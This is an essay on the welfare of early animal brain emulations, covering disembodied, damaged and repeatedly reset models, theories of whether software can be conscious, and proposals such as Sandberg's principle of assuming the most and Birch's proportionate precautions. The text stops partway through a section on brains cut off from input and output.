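# Welfare of Animal Brain Emulations That Lack a Body or Are Damaged

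## Animal brain emulation and the harms early versions could suffer

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces one particular brain's neurons, the connections between them and the way activity spreads through them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for building one in 2008. Scientists working towards emulation hope to learn how perception, memory and decisions arise from circuits of neurons, and to test treatments for brain disease on a computer before testing them on animals or patients. They have begun with the very small nervous systems of a roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. The mouse comes next, then perhaps the monkey, and finally the human.

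Mice and monkeys are sentient, meaning they have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, fear or comfort. An emulation that reproduced everything a mouse's brain does might have such experiences too, but nobody knows whether it would. Sandberg has proposed a cautious default, the principle of assuming the most, under which we treat an emulation as if it could have the same mental properties as the original animal. The concern is greatest for the first emulated mice, which may run without a body, with mistakes in their wiring, and repeatedly while engineers look for the faults. As of December 2026 nobody has emulated a mammal, so claims about these conditions rest on studies of living brains, existing simulations and philosophical argument.

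### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the living animal's brain activity, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). They use either electrodes or microscopes that detect light from neurons engineered to glow when active. Electrodes detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, but sample a few thousand cells at most. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to detect every spike. Researchers later use the recordings to adjust the model and then to check it. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

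The next step is the scan, which requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses, or junctions, through which they act on one another. But electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitter a synapse releases or which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and these determine how strongly one neuron affects the next.

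Modellers therefore have to find those values some other way. Each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, or parameters. The simplest kind adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold, while the most detailed kind simulates the flow of ions through every branch of the cell. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, counts hundreds of parameters in even one simple digital neuron with a few synapses, and a detailed one can have millions. If modellers have recordings of the animal's brain, they tune the parameters until the model fires as the brain did. Otherwise they infer the values from the wiring, which leaves a great many undetermined.

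The engineers then run the model. They compare its activity with recordings they did not use for tuning, and they connect it to a simulated or robotic body, so that the senses drive the brain, the brain moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up. Where the model differs from the animal, they look for the cause, collect more data, change the model and run it again. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this self-correcting loop as one of the main scientific attractions of emulation. It also means that the builders make many versions they know or suspect to be wrong before they reach the final one.

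### Emulation, simulation and the minimum standard

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating them. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation produces those outputs by implementing the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary would probably be invented. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either contain the trace of that memory or lack it.

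An emulated mouse would squeal when touched for the same reasons a living mouse does, so its squeal could be a sign of suffering. A cartoon mouse's squeal raises no such concern, because a programmer can produce it with one line of code.

How much of the brain must a model contain to count? On the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same authors list the requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation. It must:

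- cover approximately all the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses;
- include diverse types of cell;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without branches;
- operate at the timescale of neuronal spikes.

The threshold for "whole brain" is still changing. The report puts it at 90% of the neurons, while the website puts it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The minimum standard doesn't require learning or neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that shift whole regions of the brain between states. A model could therefore meet it without anything corresponding to the chemistry of arousal or calm. In his own essay, Schons, who led the project, argues that any viable emulation needs both hormones or similar modulatory systems and wiring that changes with activity. The report treats accuracy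 as a separate measurement, so meeting the minimum standard doesn't show that a model is accurate.

### Where the work stands

The largest detailed model of a mammal's brain tissue so far is a simulation of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. The Allen Institute in Seattle announced it in November 2025 (Dueweke, 2025). The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and a Japanese and American team ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The team took the cells' properties and wiring from the institute's databases. The published animation shows the cortex in a resting state.

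Anton Arkhipov, one of the Allen Institute scientists on the project, told the technology news site GeekWire that the model's connections cannot change with experience, that it has no neuromodulators, and that its sensory input is crude. The model covers only the cortex, which holds about ten million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments, and the computer takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on the same computer, but he warns that running a model of that size "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

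Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, has instead started with a small brain and a real connectome. Its technical post from March, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains how its engineers joined existing models of the fruit fly's brain and body. The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is c × A, where A is the number of synapses from the first to the second, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and c is a single constant for the whole brain. The neuroscientist Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that Shiu's team found c by trial and error and gave every neuron the same settings.

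The virtual body has 87 joints and moves in a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between body and brain. Virtual sugar on a leg excites taste neurons, virtual dust excites touch neurons on the antennae, and the brain's response steers the fly towards food or makes it groom. Eon Systems acknowledges that this connection is very limited. A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and the model uses only a handful. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate a fly's walk, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body. Visual input reaches the brain but hardly affects behaviour. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

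Measured against the minimum standard, each of the two models fails where the other does well.

| Requirement | Fugaku mouse cortex | Eon fly |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | No, about 10 of 70 million | Yes, about 140,000 |
| Accurate map of synapses | No, wiring drawn from databases | Yes, from a scanned fly brain |
| Diverse cell types | Yes | Barely, since all neurons share the same settings |
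| At least point neurons | Yes, hundreds of compartments each | Yes, point neurons |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Yes |

Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has nevertheless called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said the company takes seriously the possibility that the fly has experiences. Other scientists quickly objected. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's 300 neurons can control a fly's legs, lifelike walking is poor evidence that the brain controlling them is a fly's. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

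Eon's next target is the mouse, all 70 million neurons of it, within two years, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports. That looks very fast. In May 2026 the Allen Institute relayed an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fly. For the mouse, Schons thinks that better microscopy and AI tracing tools could deliver the connectome alone in about five years for $100 million, where an estimate from 2023 had allowed up to 17 years and many billions. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report, and its website discloses that he holds shares in Eon.)

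Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to emulating a mouse brain. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, cites an earlier model that ran 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The wiring of that model was largely guesswork. According to Schons, its makers extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one of them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the same team's summary of the 2025 report, identifies experimental data as the main barrier. Engineers will therefore probably be able to run a brain the size of a mouse's or a monkey's well before anyone knows what most of its parameters should be, which makes large, faulty models likely early on.

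### Three ways an early emulation could come to harm

The technical literature contains little about these harms. Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not examine ethical questions or consciousness, and their summary includes only one line on welfare, which says that constraints around animal and human welfare grow as the work moves to mammals. If an emulated mammal were sentient, three conditions of early engineering would be of particular concern.

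One possible source of harm is the lack of a body. A disembodied emulation is an emulated brain that runs without a simulated body to send it sensory signals and carry out its commands. It is the easiest kind to build, since modelling a body is a large project of its own. Eon's fly went through this stage. In its announcement, which Human Progress reposted, the company describes the 2024 model as having "motor outputs with nowhere to go". A mouse's brain without a body would lose its interoceptive signals as well as sight and touch. Interoceptive signals tell a brain about the state of its own body, such as hunger, thirst, blood pressure and breathing. Without them, the brain might have no experience at all, or something close to sleep. It might instead register their absence as an emergency, as a living brain does when breathing stops.

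An emulation could also suffer from damage, meaning wiring or settings that differ from the original brain's enough to change how it works. Tracing errors or a badly chosen parameter can cause this. In a model like Shiu's, one wrong constant would alter every connection. In living brains, disturbances of wiring and chemistry can lead to activity found in disease or injury, such as seizures. Builders may also damage a model on purpose. Schons writes that researchers studying how the fly feeds silenced most of its virtual brain to keep those parts from interfering. The uses Dueweke foresees for the simulated mouse cortex include watching seizures spread and following the damage of Alzheimer's disease through the network. This would be a harmless way to spare living mice in the present simulation, but in a sentient emulation it would amount to giving the animal the disease.

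The last is repetition. A run of an emulation may end after seconds when an engineer spots a fault. A reset then returns the model to an earlier saved state, erasing whatever happened since, and the next run begins. Engineers can also run many copies at once. The Allen Institute lists the chance to run "countless virtual experiments" among the benefits of a digital brain. Clock time is a poor measure of how much time the emulations live through. At Fugaku's speed, an hour of computing simulates just under two minutes of cortical activity. A thousand copies that each lived through one hour would add up to about six weeks of subject-time, the total time lived through across all runs and copies, measured in the animal's own time. Whether a bad minute that a reset erases counts for less than one the animal remembers is an ethical question.

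### Why permission for a species leaves these questions open

Governing emulation by species would be natural, but it would leave the treatment of each emulation unregulated. Regulators or funders might allow fly emulations now, mouse emulations once certain safeguards exist, and monkey emulations later or never. Suppose mouse emulation is allowed. One laboratory gives its mouse a carefully modelled body, a nest and other mice, and runs it once for a day. Another loads the same file without a body, changes a parameter so that the mouse has seizures, and restarts it four thousand times over a weekend. Both laboratories have followed the rule. With living animals, a laboratory that may keep mice still needs approval for what it does to them.

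The fruit fly already provides a mild version of the example. The same brain model ran without a body in 2024 and with one in 2026. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a new map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), and within days hobbyists had connected it to the video game Doom. Others put it into Minecraft, had it steer a robot or set it to trading cryptocurrency, and one commenter complained of torture. Mineault, who collected these cases, replies flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and adds that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not even close the loop from sensation to movement. He is probably right that no fly came to harm. But within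 two weeks people had put one public file, from one species, into all these different settings, and a rule based on species would not have addressed any of them.

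## Judging an emulation by the animal it copies

The best-known proposal for how to treat an emulated animal is the principle of assuming the most, from a philosopher who worked in computational neuroscience before he turned to ethics. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, presented it as a principle of analogy, under which researchers judge what they do to a virtual animal by what they would think of doing to a living one. His wording, which BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, covers "any emulated system", so it applies to people as well as mice. The argument for the principle is purely philosophical:

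1. An emulated animal may have the original's mental properties, including its capacity to suffer.
2. At present nobody can prove or disprove that it has them.
3. Denying real suffering is a worse mistake than protecting a program that feels nothing.
4. Researchers should therefore treat an emulation as they would the corresponding animal, unless evidence shows that it is different.

### How the argument works

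*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of the paper, quotes Sandberg's description of an emulation as a model with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, with the "higher level functions" following from that structure. If pain is one of those functions, a model that copies the structure would also produce pain.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes a more explicit version by Tyler Bancroft. Most neuroscientists think the brain produces consciousness. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the equations. A computer can therefore simulate a brain's activity as precisely as we like, and Bancroft concludes that we must consider the possibility that the simulation is conscious. He is right to say only "possibility", because the argument doesn't show that simulating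 the activity is enough to produce consciousness. Sandberg is just as careful. He lists functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between its causes and its effects, as an open question, and he regards emulation as a way to test it.

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicted that people would disagree about whether software can suffer and would find no easy way to prove it. He thinks a human emulation might help, since we could ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, gives a reason to doubt this. A faithful emulation would feel compelled to believe it is conscious, as the original does, and the rest of us would remain unsure. A human emulation that denied feeling anything would be more informative. A mouse emulation can't answer, so this kind of evidence seems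 unlikely to overturn the second step for a long time.

The third step, which Sandberg summarizes as "better safe than sorry", is harder to defend as a general rule. A precaution is worth taking when its burden is smaller than the expected harm it prevents, which is the probability that the emulation is sentient multiplied by the harm the experiment would do if it is. If a laboratory puts that probability at one in ten, and its experiment would give a living mouse ten hours of severe pain, the expected harm equals one hour of severe pain in an animal that certainly feels it. If a programmer can silence the pain signals in an afternoon, the laboratory should do so. But if the only alternative is to run the experiment on fifty living mice, caution about the emulation would cause 500 hours of severe pain in animals that certainly feel it.

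In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg himself reasoned that if doctors may not switch off a human patient, researchers may not switch off a human emulation in the same condition. They could then end up maintaining a large population of emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. "Better safe than sorry" is a convincing argument for easy precautions, but burdensome ones like this need a separate justification.

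Judging an emulation by the animal it copies carries over the gaps in how we protect animals. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* notes that even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, so an emulated fly would get almost no protection. Emulated mammals raise a different problem. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an ethics institute's summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect copy as "the ideal lab animal", because it could replace living ones. But a closer resemblance to a living mouse makes the copy a better replacement and also strengthens the reasons for protecting it.

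### Objections to sentience in emulations

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think the first step fails because a computer program cannot feel, however well it copies a brain. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) finds functionalism plausible for beliefs but much less so for feelings. A belief comes from perception, combines with desires to produce action and serves as a premise in reasoning, and it is hard to see what more there is to a belief. The experience of seeing green doesn't seem to consist of a role like that.

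Mandelbaum compares three theories of consciousness. Under the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. Under the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and movement, can use it. Software could meet either condition. Under the biological theory, consciousness comes from the way neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical form, and it requires the right biological machinery.

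Ned Block, the biological theory's best-known defender, relies partly on a memory experiment by George Sperling. People glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. They can name only three or four when asked for as many as possible. But if a cue picks out one row after the letters have vanished, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it is. They therefore seem to have seen all twelve. Block infers that experience contains more than the workspace makes available, so availability cannot be what makes a state conscious. This is some evidence against the global workspace theory, but it is far from showing that consciousness requires neurons. A different functional theory might account for the extra letters, and some psychologists doubt that people really experience them all.

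Mandelbaum also draws evidence from chemistry. In the roundworm, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse and can activate or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the connectome. He is surely right that wiring alone does not determine how an animal feels, but this counts more against crude emulations than against emulation in general. Hanson replies that people who discuss emulation have long expected to need detail from inside the cells, and have accepted that more detail means more work and a later date. Builders could add dopamine and serotonin to the model. If feelings depend on functions at the molecular level, as Mandelbaum thinks functionalists may have to concede, emulation is much further away but not impossible.

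The chemistry still matters for the first emulated mice, because a model can meet the minimum standard without any neuromodulators. Such a model would probably behave strangely. A former student of Mandelbaum's, commenting on Hanson's post, recalls Mandelbaum describing a connectome copy as a "sickly sloth" while the original bursts with energy. Engineers could notice such a difference. But if the biological theory is true, even a perfect emulation would feel nothing, and engineers could not tell this from its behaviour.

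Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to the same verdict on digital computers for a different reason. The theory equates consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi), which is roughly the extent to which a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. A computer's Φ depends on its physical circuits, whatever program it is running. In an ordinary processor each transistor responds to only a few others, so the machine as a whole has very little Φ, and running a mouse emulation would add none. A chip with physical circuits that matched the mouse's neurons one for one might have much more. The theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, simple network of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have more Φ than a human brain,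 and Tononi accepted this consequence.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, a view he calls biological naturalism. Living cells must continually use energy to stay alive, and Seth thinks feelings grow out of the processes that keep a body alive. An emulation can represent a cell's metabolism in numbers without having a metabolism. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point decades ago, observing that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. His point applies to pain only if pain is more like rain than like arithmetic, which a computer really does perform when it simulates someone adding.

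Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that consciousness in digital, silicon-based AI is "extraordinarily unlikely". The geneticist and neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees with them that today's systems are not conscious, but finds it a stretch to rule out future ones in principle. Seth, Block and Tononi argue in part that intelligence and consciousness are different, so clever behaviour is weak evidence of consciousness. That is a good reply to people impressed by a chatbot, but it hardly affects the case for sentience in an emulated mouse, which rests on the copied mechanism rather than on clever behaviour.

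### Replies to the objections

David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of machine consciousness. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour stays the same, including what they say about their experiences. If consciousness required living cells, it would either vanish when one particular neuron was replaced or slowly fade while the person still sincerely described vivid colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. However, defenders of integrated information theory can accept the fading, and Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a living neuron does. The thought experiment therefore makes it plausible that an emulation could be sentient, but does not prove it.

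A more modest reply is enough for Sandberg's purposes. Mandelbaum writes that nobody is in a position to say the biological theory is true, only that it remains very much alive. He was writing about the hope of becoming immortal by uploading one's mind, and somebody who pays for that wants to be confident that the upload will be conscious. With welfare, the burden falls instead on whoever wants to rule consciousness out. The two functionalist theories he describes also remain viable, so an emulated mouse might suffer. Someone who gave 80% of their confidence to theories that rule out digital sentience would still face a one-in-five chance of hurting an animal. To dismiss the risk, one would have to be nearly certain of a particular theory of consciousness, and the evidence for each is much too weak for that.

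Sandberg also gives a reason for restraint that would hold even if emulations felt nothing. He writes that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a living one's. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty towards animals on similar grounds, because he thought it hardened people towards one another. This may be a good reason not to torment emulations for fun, but it has little bearing on an engineer who is looking for a faulty parameter and doesn't want to hurt anything.

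### A moratorium or proportionate precautions

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger draws a different conclusion from this uncertainty. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at or knowingly risks producing "synthetic phenomenology", his term for artificially created conscious experience. Chomanski explains that this and similar proposals arise from the worry that engineering errors could make a system suffer, and that its builders might be unable to tell it was conscious and so have no reason to stop. Since software is easy to copy, the suffering could be enormous. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to human infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits, a comparison that fits the early mouse emulations uncomfortably well.

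Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, prefers precautions that match the risk. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. Panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, would then decide which precautions are proportionate. They would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society handles comparable cases.

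Suppose a laboratory wants to run an emulated mouse for one minute to see whether its breathing circuits produce a rhythm. If the laboratory knew the run might produce experience, it would have to wait until 2050 under Metzinger's moratorium. Sandberg would let it go ahead under the standards for a comparable experiment on a living mouse. Birch's panel would assess the particular run, and might require the team to test the breathing circuits separately first or switch off the rest of the brain.

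Metzinger's proposed ban offers the most protection against a catastrophe nobody can detect, but it has serious drawbacks. Experiments on living mice would continue in the meantime, and the ban would be hard to apply to gradual work. Engineers could add learning to Arkhipov's simulation of the mouse cortex, then dopamine, then the rest of the brain, with no obvious place to stop. Sandberg thinks that reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer, and that "we have to build these systems". If he is right, a ban would postpone the evidence that could justify lifting it. Waiting looks much better if he is wrong and theories of consciousness can improve through work on living brains.

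Birch's proposal depends on who decides what counts as a realistic possibility. West (2026) argues in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* that the proposal requires scientists to make consequential moral judgements without being accountable to the public. West would replace scientific consensus with formal expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert opinions that makes the experts' value judgements explicit. This change seems sensible for emulations, since the people who know most about a model will usually be the people building it.

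Sandberg's rule and Birch's can work together. Sandberg's gives a starting assumption about what the emulated mouse might feel, and Birch's gives a way to decide how much to do about it. Both depend on knowing enough about a comparable animal to recognise what is bad for it.

### When a healthy mouse is the wrong comparison

"The corresponding animal" could mean the mouse whose brain was scanned, or a mouse in the same condition as the emulation. These are the same for a perfect emulation with a good virtual body, but they may have little in common for an early one. Rules for keeping healthy mice concern cages, bedding, food and company, which don't help a brain without a body. An emulation with weak inhibition is more like a mouse with epilepsy, and one with surplus connections in its pain pathways is more like a mouse with nerve damage. So veterinary knowledge about injured and sick animals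 would be a better guide than the standards for healthy ones.

Because Sandberg makes an exception for contrary evidence, it matters which animal an emulation is compared with. Ars Technica asked him what would show that an emulated animal was not conscious. He said the simple case would be internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation was "not close at all". The equivalent of an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, he said, though he found that case more worrying. But damage also produces unusual activity. A laboratory that compared a faulty emulation with a healthy mouse could cite every fault as evidence that the emulation was not conscious, so the emulations at greatest risk would be the first to lose protection.

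If the laboratory compared it with a sick mouse, the same activity would be a reason to call the vet.

Sandberg does not seem to favor the lenient reading. He told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", though he was talking about human emulations.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that anyone who replicates all the functions of a human brain must also replicate its capacity for mental disorders. If the same holds for mice, an accurate mouse emulation could become disturbed because it has this capacity too. This is another reason not to treat disorder as a sign that an emulation has failed.

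Some states of an emulation may have no counterpart in a living animal, healthy or sick. A mouse with a badly malfunctioning brainstem stops breathing and dies within minutes, but an emulation with the same fault keeps running as long as the computer does, because the computer doesn't depend on the brainstem. Evolution and death limit how wrong a living brain can go, and vets have seen only cases within those limits. Beyond them, the analogy with animals gives almost no guidance, and Metzinger's advice not to run the emulation at all becomes much more attractive.

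An emulation is also more vulnerable to misuse than any living mouse. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's mental states, and can copy it without being noticed. Standards written for caged animals do not cover this kind of tampering and copying. Chomanski concludes that the ethics of creating such a dependent being is largely a question of whether institutions stop people from exploiting it.

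### Mice with human cortical tissue

Even for a living animal, species can be a poor guide to what its brain is like. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes mice that a Stanford team presented in *Nature* on 16 September. The team engineered the mice to grow up without most of their cerebral cortex, then filled the space with organoids, which are small, self-organising pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue. They did this to study disorders such as epilepsy and cerebral palsy in human tissue inside a working nervous system.

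According to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the procedure removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added about four million human ones. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, so in an ordinary mouse the animal's own cells form most of the connections before the human cells can compete. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) reports that much of the hippocampus was also missing, which left the mice with about half the usual amount of brain tissue. Researchers call such mice apallial. Soon after birth, the team gave some of them four organoids each.

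Even without grafts, the apallial mice moved well. Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, told NPR that nobody could tell by looking at them that half the brain was gone, although they did poorly on memory tasks. The grafted mice did better at memory and at interacting with other mice, and their spontaneous behaviour, when analysed, fell between that of normal and apallial mice. All three groups pulled away from heat and touch similarly but, as Lavazza points out, this does not show that the unpleasantness of pain was unchanged.

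In one respect the grafted mice fell outside the range between the normal and apallial mice, spending less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either group. They also stood on their hind legs less often than the normal mice. Researchers conventionally read both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety, though neither establishes conscious distress. So these mice had no obvious "corresponding animal", and estimating their welfare as midway between the two known conditions would have missed this result. A damaged emulation that combines several faults could surprise its builders in the same way.

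It is unclear what the human tissue contributed. Stanford Report refers to "working connections" with the mouse brain, but in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich considers the integration well documented only in cells and anatomy, not in function. He notes that the graft's activity still resembles that of developing tissue. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research calls the animal "a highly artificial construct" and thinks nobody can yet say whether it reproduces properties of a human brain.

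Lavazza argues that we should not treat sentience here as a fixed property of the host species. The altered mouse might suffer more than before, suffer as much but lose the familiar ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that are hard to interpret. All three could happen to an emulation, and one without a body would almost certainly lose the familiar ways of showing suffering, because it cannot squeal, flinch or hide.

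The apallial mouse has the deeper brain but very little cortex, roughly the reverse of the simulation that ran on Fugaku, which has a cortex but no deeper brain. Lavazza writes that cortical and deeper structures may both contribute to pain and awareness, so losing most of the cortex need not abolish conscious pain. By the same reasoning, an emulation of only part of a mouse's brain could not count as harmless merely because it was incomplete. The comparison is limited because Seth's doubts about computers apply to anything running on Fugaku but not to the mouse, which is alive.

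The Stanford team stopped its experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection that some researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness in human development. Nita Farahany, a Duke University law professor who served unpaid on the project's external ethics board, told NPR she agreed with stopping there, but wondered whether an animal on its way to consciousness might already have interests. The limit addresses what the human tissue might come to feel, but does much less to protect the mouse, which may have been able to suffer from the start.

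Lavazza therefore wants researchers to reassess the animals' welfare repeatedly as the graft matures, and supports a proposal, which Farahany co-wrote, for scheduled checks and for oversight committees that can pause or stop the study. An emulation would need the same reassessment whenever engineers changed its wiring or settings, since a single edit can alter it more than months of growth alter a graft. Lavazza would also count the harm done in producing the animals. The breeders culled most of the littermates that had an intact cortex, to reduce competition for resources. For an emulated mouse, the count would include every faulty version that engineers ran before one worked.

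## Whether a brain with no input or output is conscious

If a disembodied emulation experiences nothing, running it cannot hurt it, however faithful the copy is. There is no emulated mammal to examine, but injury, drugs and surgery have cut living brains off from the world to various degrees. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) examines what those cases imply. It defines an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by input from the world or the body and cannot be expressed through movement. The paper argues that such islands may be possible, and that medicine may already have created some.

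Seth, a neuroscientist, doubts that computers can be conscious. This is compatible with the view that an isolated brain could be conscious, because an isolated brain is still alive. Evidence from isolated living brains applies to emulations only if software can feel at all. If it can, this is the best evidence we have about how disconnection would affect an emulation.

### From partial to complete isolation

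Bayne and colleagues begin with people whose brains have lost some of their input or output. Someone who goes blind can still picture things, dream in images and hallucinate. Direct electrical stimulation of the cortex can produce sights, sounds, touches and sensations from inside the body without any signal from the sense organs. Output can be lost through damage to the brainstem, which can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person can only blink and move the eyes up and down. Some patients lose these movements too. Patients who can still blink hold conversations, so it would be odd to suppose that losing the ability to blink makes the others unconscious.

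Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, comes closest to removing both the brain's input and its output. Paralysis can become total, most sensation disappears, and the loss of reflexes can make the patient look brain-dead. Yet the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows normal waking patterns or mild slowing. Some patients who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

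None of these people is completely cut off, since some pathway survives or comes back, which is how anyone knows about the experience. The argument extrapolates from them, and a critic could reply that the remaining input is what sustains consciousness. If so, one would expect experience to dim as sensation fails, but many Guillain-Barré patients report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations.

Bayne and colleagues then consider three candidates for complete isolation, one of which is a brain outside the skull. Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation and many cell functions, including some activity at synapses, returned for several hours. The team saw no brain-wide activity, but the solution they pumped through the brains contained a drug that inhibits neurons, so such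 activity was very unlikely. Physiologists have also kept whole guinea-pig brains working with a pump. *In vitro large-scale experimental and theoretical studies* describes one in which stimulating the nerve tract for smell made neurons fire deeper in the brain. This is the closest case to a rodent brain without a body, but a working circuit does not show that the brain has experiences.

Brain organoids are another possible example of consciousness without input or output. They have never had contact with the world, and some theorists think consciousness requires a history of such contact. That reason for doubt would not apply to an emulated adult mouse, because its wiring comes from an animal that interacted with the world for months.

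The last candidate is cortex that surgeons have disconnected inside a living person's head. It is the only candidate for which there is good evidence about awake patients.

In 2018, Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues judged consciousness "extremely remote" in slices of human brain, because the slices have no sensory input and cannot communicate with other regions or produce movement. They were probably right about slices, which are tiny, but the paralysed patients show that a lack of input and output is a poor reason by itself.

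### Losing the senses and losing arousal

Discussions of disembodied brains often fail to distinguish the loss of input, the loss of output and the loss of arousal. The arousal systems are groups of cells, mostly in the upper brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain, that keep the cortex awake by steadily sending it signals and neuromodulators. A brain can lose its sensory input and keep its arousal systems, and the living cases differ greatly in how intact these systems are.

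| Case | Sensory input | Movement | Arousal systems | Evidence about experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Largely normal | Eyes only, or none | Working | Patients communicate by eye |
| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Very little | None | Working | Some patients remember it |
| Vivid dreaming | Very little | Very little | Partly active | Reports on waking |
| Ketamine, at some doses | Little or none | None | Altered by the drug | Reports on waking |
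| Cat brain without spinal cord | Head only | Head only | Working | Normal sleeping and waking rhythms |
| Cat forebrain without brainstem | Sight and smell | Very little | Mostly missing | Sleep-like rhythms at first |
| Cortex after hemispherotomy | None, or smell alone | None | Missing | Sleep-like rhythms for years |

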